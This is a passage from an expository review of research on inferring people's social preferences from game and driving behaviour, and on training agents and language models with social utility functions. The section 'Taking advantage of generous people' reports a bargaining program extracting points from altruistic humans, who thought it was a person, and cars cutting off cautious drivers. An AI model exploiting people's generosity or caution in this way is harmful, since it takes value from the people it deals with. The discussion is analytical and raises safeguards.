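Players may also be wrong about each other's aims. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) considers two cars that block each other because each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's aims may conclude that both want to stay where they are. Khan and colleagues instead infer what each driver wants and what each thinks the other wants. In their model, each driver works out an equilibrium of the game they think they are playing and carries out their own part of it.

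This requires many more estimates. With three drivers, there are nine things to infer instead of three, because each driver's view of the other two drivers' aims must be inferred as well as the driver's own aim. Khan and colleagues also prove that the search can have local minima where an algorithm may settle on a wrong explanation.

Both problems appeared in their simulation. At first, their method wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. When one car began to change lanes, the estimate of what its driver had believed quickly became correct. The estimate of the other driver's belief never became fully correct, because once the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected how anyone drove. Still, the method correctly attributed the deadlock to a misunderstanding, which an observer who assumed shared knowledge could not have done.

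### How much does play rule out?

An observer can avoid assuming a particular form of noise by looking for every set of payoffs consistent with the observed play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data this takes. The set of consistent payoffs is never empty, since payoffs of zero again fit any behaviour.

If both people in the joint project always contribute, a Nash equilibrium implies only that 5(1 + w) is at least 2, so w is at least −0.6. Selfish, kind and mildly spiteful people all fit. But suppose one person contributes 999 times in 1,000 while the other always does. In an exact equilibrium, people mix two actions only if they are indifferent between them, so because of a single missed contribution, w would have to be exactly −0.6, which represents a rather spiteful attitude.

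Barbara and colleagues prove that this kind of jump can make it impossible to recover the set reliably from any fixed amount of data, because an action someone never takes looks the same as one they take extremely rarely. The problem becomes solvable if every action players use has some minimum probability, or if the observer allows for small mistakes. In the joint project, allowing an average loss of one cent per round would widen the range for w from exactly −0.6 to between about −0.6 and 1.4, which reflects the uncertainty better but gives very little indication of whether the person is kind.

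### From simulated players to people

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods only on simulated agents in a quantal response equilibrium. They also assume that the agents know each other's own rewards, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Strangers may know how much money the other person will get but not how much that person enjoys it. Someone who cares about a new colleague but misjudges what the colleague wants might then seem indifferent or even hostile.

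Their assumption that altruism is the same towards everyone is harder to defend. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people's feelings about being ahead depend strongly on whether they like the other person. If Ana's altruism can differ between partners, we can no longer infer her motive from seeing her with both Ben and Cleo. Her 60% and 52% would also fit someone who values passing plates at 0.1, gives Ben a weight of about 0.38 and gives Cleo a weight of zero. Reciprocity causes a similar problem, because Ana may pass more plates to Ben to reward him for working hard.

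One way to check is to keep the partner the same and vary how useful help is to them. For example, an experimenter could vary how many of Ben's deliveries succeed, with Ana knowing that Ben doesn't control this. If she still passes him more plates when they do him more good, it is probably not because she likes him more or wants to reward his effort.

People also take time to learn what a partner will do, whereas an equilibrium describes behaviour that has already settled. If Ana is still finding out how reliable Cleo is, her early choices reflect outdated expectations. An analyst who pools them with her later choices may mistake her learning for a change in how much she cares about Cleo, or may average the two into a weight on Cleo's interests that was not accurate at any point.

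## How do agents use a model of people's social preferences?

An agent that maximises only its own score can still gain from knowing how much people care about others, because that concern affects which offers people accept and when they give way. Researchers have built such agents for bargaining games and for traffic.

### A bargaining program

*Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that bargains with people in a game called Colored Trails. Two players stand on a board of 16 coloured squares. Each has four tiles and must give up one of the matching colour to enter a square. Reaching the goal square earns 100 points, each unused tile earns 5, and a player who doesn't reach the goal loses 10 for every square of remaining distance. The proposer can suggest one exchange of tiles, which the responder accepts or rejects, with no further bargaining.

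The program plays the proposer, so it needs to predict whether a person will accept. It describes each offer by four features, with gains measured against what each player would score without a deal:

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Individual benefit | Responder's gain |
| Aggregate utility | Responder's gain + proposer's gain |
| Advantage of trade | Responder's gain − proposer's gain |
| Advantage of outcome | Responder's final score − proposer's final score |

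The responder's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and the chance that they accept follows the logit rule, with k = 1 and a utility of 0 for rejecting.

To find the weights, Gal and colleagues had 32 people play 192 games against each other for a cent a point. They fitted a mixture of types by expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each game's responder belonged to each type. If the first type makes up 36% of responders and would accept an offer 80% of the time, and the second type would accept it 40% of the time, then a responder's acceptance raises the probability of the first type from 36% to 53%. The second step resets each type's share to its average probability over all the games. It also adjusts each type's weights to fit the decisions better, counting each game in proportion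 to that type's probability.

When the researchers allowed three types, the third got almost no probability, so they used two, with shares of 36% and 63%. Both put a high weight on aggregate utility. The first also cared about finishing ahead, and the second about gaining more from the trade. These types are less closely tied to individuals than the three Bruhin and colleagues found in Zurich. The fit treats every game as if it had a new responder, so the same person can count as one type in one round and as the other in the next.

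The program then makes the offer with the highest expected score, which is the average over the two types of

P(accept) × score with the deal + (1 − P(accept)) × score without it.

On one board, the program would score 75 without a deal and the responder would score 150. One exchange would bring the program to 180 and the responder to 155, a gain of 105 points for the program. Another would bring both to 170, a gain of 95 for the program. The equal offer is better for the program if people are at least 1.11 times as likely to accept it, for example if they accept it 90% of the time and the unequal offer 80% of the time. The program made the equal offer and the responder accepted. A rival program made the unequal offer and the responder rejected it. So a selfish objective can lead to a fair offer when the agent expects people to reject unfair ones. The researchers took the rejection as a sign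 that responders cared about equality, although the equal offer also gave the responder 15 more points.

### Twenty-one boards

The evaluation used 21 boards and ten new people. On each board, four proposers each made at most one offer to a human responder. One proposer was human, and another was the program with the learned model. The third always proposed the best deal for itself that left the responder no worse off, which is the Nash equilibrium. The fourth proposed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' utilities.

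| Proposer | Total points | Accepted | Rejected | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learned model earned 18% more than people did. This lead was 440 points, little more than four bonuses for reaching the goal, so a few lucky deals could account for it. It was significant only at the 10% level, while the model's lead over the Nash equilibrium was significant at the 5% level. Gal and colleagues report no test against Nash bargaining. The same ten people supplied all the responses, so the 21 games are less informative than 21 independent ones would be.

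The totals suggest how the program won. All four proposers played the same boards, and a rejected offer left the proposer with the same score as no offer. Since the program and the human proposers each closed 16 deals, the program must have gained an average of 27.5 more points per deal. It also made an offer on every board. Because rejection didn't lower its score, any offer that would raise the score if accepted was better than none, however unlikely the responder was to agree.

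### Good predictions from unreadable weights

It is tempting to treat the weights as a description of the responders. When the researchers fitted a single type, they got weights of 7.00 for individual benefit, 5.42 for aggregate utility, 0.40 for advantage of outcome and 4.00 for advantage of trade. They concluded that this responder was highly competitive and would hurt the other player to do better. The weights can't support that conclusion, because three of the features overlap:

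advantage of trade = 2 × individual benefit − aggregate utility.

For example, if an offer gives the responder 20 points and the proposer 60, the individual benefit is 20, the aggregate utility is 80 and the advantage of trade is 2 × 20 − 80 = −40. Now consider three responders who put no weight on advantage of outcome:

| | Individual benefit | Aggregate utility | Advantage of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
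| First | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | −1 |

The first responder seems to care about their own gain and the group's, the second seems keen to come out ahead, and the third seems to like it when the other player gains more. But all three have the same utility, 4 × the responder's gain + 1 × the proposer's gain, so any given offer is equally likely to be accepted by each of them. An observer could infer an altruism weight of 0.25 from their behaviour, but not which description is right.

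More games would not help. The researchers adjusted the weights by gradient descent, which moves them only in directions that change the predictions. With features measured in points, the final weights would therefore depend partly on the starting weights, which the researchers deliberately chose to emphasise different features for each type.

They rescaled each feature so that its smallest value became −1 and its largest became 1. How much a point matters therefore depends on the feature's range as well as its weight, and the paper does not give the ranges. If the single type's weights applied directly to points, they would imply a slightly positive weight on the proposer's gain, the opposite of competitive, but without the ranges even the sign is uncertain.

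The rescaling also changes the ambiguity. A rescaled feature is zero at the middle of its range, which need not be the point where nobody gains. The change of weights that used to leave every utility unchanged will then usually add the same constant to the utility of every offer. The model has no separate term for people's general readiness to accept offers, so the weights have to account for it too. Unlimited data might now single out one set of weights, but only by using this general readiness, which may have little to do with how people feel about the other player.

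The program uses only the predicted chances of acceptance, so none of this harms it. This would matter only to someone who wanted an agent to act on some of these motives and not others, because each of the three responders in the table would lead to a different agent.

### Estimating a driver's social value orientation

A driverless car turning left across traffic has to predict whether an oncoming driver will slow down. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) predict this by estimating the driver's social value orientation, an angle that expresses how the driver weighs their own reward against another's.

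The program first learns the reward functions from recorded driving. For each candidate angle, it then computes a Nash equilibrium between the vehicles, which gives the path the driver would take. It rates an angle as more likely the closer this path is to the one the driver took. It then uses the most likely angle to predict what the driver will do next.

The test used 92 merges onto a congested US highway. The errors below are squared distances between predicted and actual positions, relative to the simplest model's error.

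| Model of the drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Each treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.753 |

The paper's headline 25% reduction in error compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of modelling a game at all. Compared with the selfish game, the social term reduces the squared error by 20%, or the error in distance by about 11%. The social model also has an extra number for each driver, and adjusting it during the merge could reduce the error even if it measured something other than concern for others.

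The angle used to represent how a driver weighs other people's interests against their own seems to describe what the driver is doing at that moment. In one merge studied by Schwarting and colleagues, the driver in the destination lane looked selfish after two seconds, more generous after five as their car dropped back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. People's values presumably don't change that quickly. The study also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but a merging driver is running out of lane and may push in because they have no alternative.

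### Courtesy

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, use a different social term. They define a car's courtesy cost as

max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in an alternative situation).

Unlike an altruism weight, this penalises the car for making someone worse off than in the alternative but gives it no credit for making them better off. The penalty therefore depends on which alternative is used. Suppose a person wants to make a right turn into the path of an approaching driverless car. If the alternative is a road without the car, a courteous car slows down and lets the person turn. If the alternative is that the car keeps its speed, the person would have to wait anyway, so the car can go first without being penalised.

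To test whether people drive courteously, the researchers estimated drivers' cost functions from 100 lane changes on a Californian highway, with and without the courtesy term, and used them to plan paths for 53 other lane changes. The version without the term represented a selfish driver who cares about speed, comfort, reaching the new lane and keeping a distance from other cars. Adding courtesy brought the planned paths significantly closer to what people did and left larger gaps for the car behind.

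Other papers define or apply courtesy differently. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also measures courtesy by the extra cost to the other driver, but predicts that drivers with right of way will care less about it. A courtesy weight learned from merging drivers may therefore be wrong for the drivers they merge in front of. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) measures courtesy by how little a car changes what the other driver would probably have done without it. By that measure, even a change that helps the other driver counts against the car.

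### Do newer models confirm the gain?

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates each driver's angle from three seconds of motion and feeds it to a neural network that generates possible paths. Treating every driver as selfish gave an average error of 0.33 metres on US highways and 0.30 on German ones. Estimating the angles reduced these errors to 0.28 and 0.24 (by 15% and 20%). But setting everyone's angle to 45° gave 0.31 and 0.28, so some of the gain required no knowledge of individual drivers.

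A more direct comparison of selfish and social driving, however, gives some support to modelling drivers as selfish. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted several versions of one model to 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. In the selfish version, each driver minimises their own cost, which includes avoiding collisions. In the cooperative version, all the drivers minimise the total cost. When the models were given only each vehicle's route, the selfish version predicted positions with an average error of 7.45 metres, compared with 7.77 for the cooperative version. The gap widened to 0.42 metres for vehicles with others nearby. When the models were also given where each vehicle would end up, the cooperative version was slightly better, but not significantly so.

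This is evidence against drivers caring about everyone equally, but they may still have milder concern for others. The cooperative version corresponds to an altruism weight of 1, far above the average that Bruhin and colleagues found, and Khakpour and colleagues did not test weights between the selfish and cooperative versions. The selfish version also had a small advantage of 0.15 metres for vehicles with nobody nearby, where concern for others should make no difference, so some of its lead probably has another cause.

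### Concern or caution?

In Zhou and colleagues' model, the "social" part of the reward includes keeping a safe distance, so a cautious driver looks considerate even if they only care about not crashing themselves. The estimates can also be hard to believe. In one example, the estimated angle for a slow-moving driver rises to about 135°, which would mean that the driver wants their own trip to go badly.

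A similar problem affects *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 96 people played 3,456 games in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing, and the researchers computed each player's angle from moment to moment. In the smoothest games, the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, with one player going and the other giving way. But a collision wiped out both scores and deducted a further 100 or 150 points, while crossing first earned only 50, so even a selfish player should give way if they expect the other not to stop. The pattern may still be useful to AI agents. One that used it together with two other principles scored 43% more with people than people scored with each other, although this doesn't show how much the angles contributed.

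Caution alone can explain much of how drivers behave when merging. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) modelled nine pairs of people in a simple merging simulator. Each simulated driver ignores the other's outcomes and makes a new plan when the perceived risk of a collision passes a personal threshold. The model roughly reproduced who went first, how large the gaps were and who did most of the adjusting. In one pair, the left driver usually made way and the right driver hardly reacted, so one might look generous and the other selfish. The model matched this behaviour with risk thresholds of 0.49 and 0.63. But Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same people's driving, set ten other parameters by hand and did not compare the model with one that includes concern for others. Their result shows that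 caution could be enough to explain the behaviour in this simulator, but it does not show that people lack concern for others.

To separate the two motives, an experimenter could change what the other driver gains while keeping the risk the same. Suppose that giving way costs a driver 2 seconds, saves the other driver 4, and reduces the risk of a crash by an amount worth r seconds to the driver. The net gain from giving way is

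4w + r − 2.

An altruist with w = 0.5 and r = 0 gives way half the time, and so does a cautious driver with w = 0 and r = 2. If the other driver would now save 8 seconds at the same risk, the altruist gives way 88% of the time (with k = 1) and the cautious driver still half the time. In ordinary traffic, the other driver's benefit rarely changes while the risk stays the same, since a larger gap is usually both easier for the other driver and safer. It may not even be possible to estimate how cautious people are from ordinary traffic. Khakpour and colleagues could not identify the weight on avoiding conflicts for 71% of the drivers they checked, because crossing vehicles seldom came close enough for it to matter.

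The difference could become important as driverless cars spread. If people learn that these cars always brake in time, r falls to zero. The cautious driver would then give way only 12% of the time, while the altruist would still give way half the time. A car that had mistaken caution for altruism would wrongly predict the same rate for both.

### Taking advantage of generous people

On one board in Colored Trails, the program would have scored 45 and the responder 170 without a deal. The program proposed an exchange that changed the scores to 70 and 150, and the responder agreed, giving up 20 points for nothing in return. Only one person had accepted such a proposal in the games used for training, but the program made four in the evaluation and people accepted them all. An altruism weight above 0.8 would explain the responder's choice on this board. So would guilt (β) above 0.44, because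 the exchange cut the responder's lead from 125 to 80. The experimenters had led participants to believe that they were playing against people, so the responders thought they were helping another person.

This exchange raised the total by 5 points, but the program would also have proposed one in which the responder lost 20 points and it gained 5, if that had given it the highest expected score. The responder's losses affect its choice only because they make acceptance less likely.

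An agent that can choose whom to ask will mostly ask the people who give most. The request above cost the responder 80 cents for each dollar the program gained. By Bruhin and colleagues' estimates, strong altruists who are ahead would just about accept that price, while moderate altruists would refuse it. As the agent gets better at telling these people apart, the strong altruists bear more of the cost.

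The same knowledge is useful to driverless cars. In a simulation by Schwarting and colleagues, a driverless car waits for two selfish drivers to pass, then turns left in front of an altruistic one who slows down. Human drivers do this too, and it keeps traffic moving. But Sun and colleagues observed that cars designed to anticipate people's reactions had begun to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. These tactics work on cautious drivers as well as kind ones, since both will brake.

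One safeguard is to forbid the agent from making offers that leave the other person worse off. This would have blocked the request for 20 points, but the 5-point gain in the total would also have been lost. A courtesy term penalises such harm instead of forbidding it, and Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than human drivers, particularly when nobody is on board. An agent could also value other people's outcomes in its own objective. Without safeguards like these, people may learn to refuse machines what they would give each other. A model trained on how people treat each other would then overestimate their generosity to the agent.

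## What happens when an agent is trained to maximise a social utility?

An agent that cares about others may still fail to help them. It has to learn which actions help, and in a group, some agents have to do the unpleasant jobs. Researchers have studied this mainly with groups of reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error to increase their rewards.

A simple test is Escape Room, one of three games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). In each round, five agents choose whether to pull a lever, stand at a door or wait. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1. If at least three agents pull it in the same round, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling the lever and two at the door, but selfish agents never pull the lever because doing so only benefits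 others.

Suppose instead that each agent also gives the others' average reward a weight of w, and that two agents are pulling the lever and two are at the door. If the fifth agent pulls too, it loses 1 and the others average (10 + 10 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4.5. If it waits, it gets 0 and the others average −0.5. Pulling is therefore better if w is above 0.2. But if nobody else is pulling, the agent would lose 1 without helping anyone, so it does better to wait whatever the value of w. Altruistic agents can therefore get stuck in the room too, unless enough of them happen to try the lever together during training.

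Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, and McKee and colleagues (2020) gave them social value orientations. Both kinds of agent cooperated more than selfish ones. Of the two parts of inequity aversion, guilt made agents share work that benefited everyone, while envy gave them a reason to punish those who took too much.

Hughes and colleagues' agents compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less, so their weights can't be interpreted like those from a one-off experiment. Suppose a running total keeps 90% of its value at each step, and an agent eats an apple worth 1 while the others have nothing. The agent is ahead by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, and guilt reduces its utility at every step. Ignoring discounting, the guilt adds up to 10β, so the agent should leave the apple alone if β is above 0.1. An agent with the average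 human β of about 0.33 would therefore not eat it.

### Judging others by one's own experience

These earlier agents could see each other's rewards, which people and most machines cannot do. During training, Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see what the others observe and do, but no reward except its own. The agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same prediction to the others. An agent that once got 10 for reaching the open door will predict that another agent reaching it also gets 10.

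The researchers either included these estimates in the agent's reward or used them only to decide which of its past actions to reinforce. In some versions they also added a look-ahead term, the future reward the agent would expect if it were in the other agent's position.

In the other two games, each apple is worth a reward of 1. In Clean Up, five agents share a river, and apples stop growing when waste fills it, but cleaning the river brings no reward. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share patches where apples grow back only if some are left nearby. An agent there can also fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50.

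In Escape Room, the best agents reached the optimum of 17 without seeing anyone else's reward. In Clean Up, they collected about as many apples as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, altruistic agents achieved twice the total of selfish ones and left apples on the trees much longer, though agents that saw the true rewards collected even more. In the same game, envy led inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards to almost stop harvesting or fire at one another, and they finished with an average total of −1,935.

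In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true rewards. An agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When agents with the true rewards had a strong aversion to being better off than others, they stopped eating altogether. The look-ahead term corrects this mistake. Only the agents using estimates had that term in this comparison, so their advantage probably comes from looking ahead and not from the estimates themselves.

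When agents could see only part of the map, the same term made them compare positions they could not judge properly, and cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed. A more basic limitation is that each agent assumes the others want what it wants. The researchers tested this by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Those two ate about as many apples as the others, but the same was true in groups that saw the true rewards. Knowing which agents valued apples more was therefore not enough to get more apples to them.

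### Who does the cleaning?

In Clean Up, the group that collected the most apples had altruistic agents with access to the true rewards. It collected 1,530 apples, an average of about 300 per agent, but its poorest member got none. Two agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The agents' utility formula gave them little reason to reduce this inequality, because it counts an apple for a rich neighbour as much as one for a poor neighbour.

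Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead term collected about 12% fewer apples than the other group, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The total number of apples collected does not measure how evenly the agents shared the apples and the work.

Sharing was harder in Escape Room, where the same agents stayed at the lever each time in every group that opened the door. Some agents were given a record of who had done well in earlier episodes, so that gains for those already ahead counted for less. This spread the work at the lever among the agents, but the total fell to about a quarter of the optimum because they had no way to tell whose turn it was.

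Mohamed and colleagues chose the weights separately for each game and group size, so their results show only that some weights work in each game, and don't show whether people's weights would. In a single round of Escape Room, for instance, Fehr and Schmidt's formula favours pulling the third lever only if β is above 2 + 11α, because the agent that pulls it falls far behind the agents at the door. Fehr and Schmidt thought even a β of 1 was implausible. The look-ahead term helped the inequity-averse agents that opened the door.

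### Moral rewards for a language model

The same approach works on language models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move.

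| Reward | Definition | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own points | To defect |
| Utilitarian | Own points + opponent's points | To cooperate |
| Rule | −3 for defecting against someone who just cooperated | To keep the rule almost always, and mostly cooperate |
| Selfish with rule | Own points, with the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time, but keep the rule |

The utilitarian reward is linear altruism with w = 1, so whoever trains the model must know or estimate what the opponent receives. The rule requires only a memory of the opponent's last move. The selfish model was short-sighted, since steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 3 a round, while steady defection earns 4 once and 1 a round after that.

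Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games. The model trained on the rule still almost never broke it. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly everywhere, including in a game where the players could get the highest total payoff only by defecting.

Training on the prisoner's dilemma could not have taught the model to maximise the total payoff rather than always cooperate, because both policies earn the same rewards in that game. Cooperating raises the players' total by 2 whatever the opponent does, from 4 to 6 or from 2 to 4. This is the reverse of the observer's problem of identifying a reward from behaviour, since a reward may not determine how a model behaves outside the game it was trained on. Tennant and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but also suggest that the model may have been unable to take the opponent's last move into account.

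The models had partly learned which words to produce. Their behaviour stayed similar when the researchers renamed the two actions, but changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the old names.

### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues calculated what a person with a given utility function would do, wrote out the reasoning, and trained GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to reproduce it. They used no rewards.

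They first tested the untrained model on the games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people: six versions each of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. They prompted GPT-4o to state what it would do in each role and to predict what others would do. They then fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's formula, which combines envy (α), guilt (β) and Kantian morality (κ), to these answers.

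The estimates for GPT-4o were 0.04 for envy, 0.61 for guilt and 0.05 for Kantian morality. Its guilt estimate was about two and a half times the human estimate of 0.24. Lu and colleagues treat these numbers as a summary of behaviour, not as the model's real preferences, partly because its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. Prompting it to be purely self-interested also had little effect on some choices, and it still returned cooperation almost every time.

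They then built a selfish agent, with all three weights at zero, and a Kantian one, with κ = 0.5 and no envy or guilt. The training examples came only from the sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's choice. One example for the selfish agent used these payoffs:

- 81 each if both cooperate
- 38 each if both defect
- 90 for a lone defector and 34 for the cooperator.

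Lu and colleagues assumed that the other player cooperates as often as participants in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment expected on average: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. Cooperating first then has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, and defecting first has an expected payoff of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. A selfish player would cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

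A Kantian with κ = 0.5 would also cooperate first at these payoffs, but would return cooperation. This lowers their expected payoff by about 1.5 points, but raises the average payoff against a copy of themselves from 62 (halfway between 90 and 34) to 81.

Each agent got 400 such examples with different payoffs. For 320 of them, the researchers chose payoffs where the intended utility function led to different choices than alternatives such as altruism and inequity aversion would. The table shows how the agents then played the original 18 games.

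| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trusts the other player | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money when trusted | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

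Training clearly changed the model's behaviour, and the two agents differ most in returning cooperation, which is where they should differ most. But some of the selfish agent's choices were not selfish. It returned money in more than half of the trust games, even though keeping the money would have earned it more. In the ultimatum game with the lowest offer, it always rejected 15 points and got 10 instead.

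Lu and colleagues tested OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini without any such training. These models behaved much more like a purely selfish agent, accepting every unequal offer and returning nothing in the trust games.

### Did the agents learn their utility functions?

Since the researchers chose the weights, they could fit the formula to each trained agent and see whether the same numbers came back.

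| | Selfish target | Selfish estimate | Kantian target | Kantian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt (β) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The agent trained to be selfish still shows about as much guilt as people do. Training raised its Kantian weight, κ, from 0.05 to 0.17, which is further from the target and above the human value of 0.10. The agent trained to be Kantian came close to its target for κ but kept most of GPT-4o's guilt.

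Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the selfish agent's κ. One is that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because its expected payoff is then close to what it would get against a copy of itself. This explanation does not fit the selfish agent well, since that agent always cooperated first and never returned cooperation, but expected others to cooperate first about half the time and to return cooperation about half the time. It fits the Kantian agent better, since that agent did expect others to behave much as it did.

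Lu and colleagues' other suggestion is more convincing: there were too few examples, or they were too similar. The selfish agent cooperated first in every prisoner's dilemma, even when its own stated beliefs made this a bad choice. In one game, those beliefs implied that it would get 27.5 points from cooperating first and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues think the agent learned this habit because they had selected so many examples in which cooperating first was correct. They selected these to distinguish the selfish agent from one that dislikes being behind.

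The problem may be worse than this. A player who dislikes being behind would make all the same choices as a selfish player whenever the selfish player would defect first. If the selection ruled out such cases, all 320 selected examples had the same answer, which was to cooperate first and always defect second. An agent could have been right at least 80% of the time by repeating that answer without any calculation, and the trained agent gave that answer throughout the test.

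Fitting the formula can also make this habit look like morality. Two copies of a player who cooperates first and defects second average 50 points in most of the test games, while two copies who always defect get between 15 and 30. A positive κ therefore helps the formula fit the habit, even if the agent never considered what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

Lu and colleagues don't explain the Kantian agent's remaining guilt, but training on one game probably left habits from other games in place. In the ultimatum game, they say a Kantian should offer the unequal split and accept any offer, since two copies share 100 points either way. The trained agent instead always offered an equal split, as GPT-4o nearly always had, and rejected about half of the unequal offers.

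Two details of the method may have made things worse. The examples taught the agents to reason step by step before answering, but the test limited answers to 20 characters, too few for any reasoning. The published template for the Kantian examples also mistakenly credits a player who always cooperates first with a moral gain from forgiving defection. This is a mistake because two copies of that player would never face a defection, so some of the written reasoning may have contradicted the answer it was supposed to support.

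The gap between targets and estimates could still come partly from the estimation. To check, one could simulate a perfectly selfish player in the same 18 games and fit the formula to its choices. If the estimated weights were zero, the gap would come from the training.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on problems unlike those they were trained on. One, from a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, involves a self-driving car that must kill either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. All the models always judged it moral to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians, so that question did not distinguish them. The researchers then asked each agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians, when the agent was in the car with someone else.

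| | With a family member | With a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Selfish agent | 20 | 88 |
| Kantian agent | 66 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish agent's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest. But the buyer would die in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer would reject this car both times and want one that protects its passengers. The selfish agent rated that car at 0 and 1. Its 20 is an average of extreme ratings, which vary so much that it must have answered 0 in about 80% of runs and 100 in the rest. The Kantian agent was consistent, as Kantian ethics might lead one to expect, but GPT-4o was nearly as consistent without the training.

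The other test was a market with two sellers, each run by an agent that set a price in each of 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. Two selfish sellers in a single round would charge $1.473, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.925. One prompt told the agents to avoid undermining long-run profit, and the other encouraged them to experiment and reminded them that lower prices sell more.

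| Pair of sellers | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, competition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.838 | $1.528 |
| Selfish agents | $1.726 | $1.475 |
| Kantian agents | $1.639 | $1.436 |

Lu and colleagues consider the Kantian agents' low prices consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. However, the utility function in the training examples implies high prices. It gives weight to what a player would earn if the other player did the same, and none to customers. Two sellers who charge the same price earn most at the monopoly price. If payoffs are profits, two Kantians with κ = 0.5 would charge about $1.71 in a single round, well above the selfish price.

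The low prices are therefore not evidence that the Kantian utility function carried over to the market. The agents may have learned something vaguer, such as being nice or avoiding greed. With three runs for each pair and prompt, chance could also explain some of the differences.

Fine-tuning also unexpectedly raised the model's resistance to prompts designed to get around its safety rules, from 0.22 to 0.84 on one benchmark, while factual accuracy barely changed. Training on any kind of careful reasoning might have had the same effect, so it is hard to attribute the increase to a particular utility function.

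### Should an agent copy people's social weights?

An agent that acts for someone has a good reason to copy that person's weights, because it is spending their money. A user with an altruism weight of 0.2, for example, would keep the $10 in the $10 menu. An agent with w = 0.57 would give up $3 of the user's money so that a stranger could have $7, which the user might reasonably resent.

Some unattractive weights, such as envy, are also useful. A person with an envy weight of 1 rejects any offer below $3.33 out of $10, and a proposer who knows this will offer at least that much. If the person's agent has no envy and accepts anything, proposers will learn to offer a cent. But a fixed minimum offer could protect the agent equally well, without giving it a utility that rises when someone else loses money.

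The main argument against copying people's social utility functions is that the agent would copy their spite too. About 10% of Bruhin and colleagues' students would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who had more than they did. In a laboratory this costs a stranger a few dollars, but an agent with the same utility weights could do it in thousands of negotiations.

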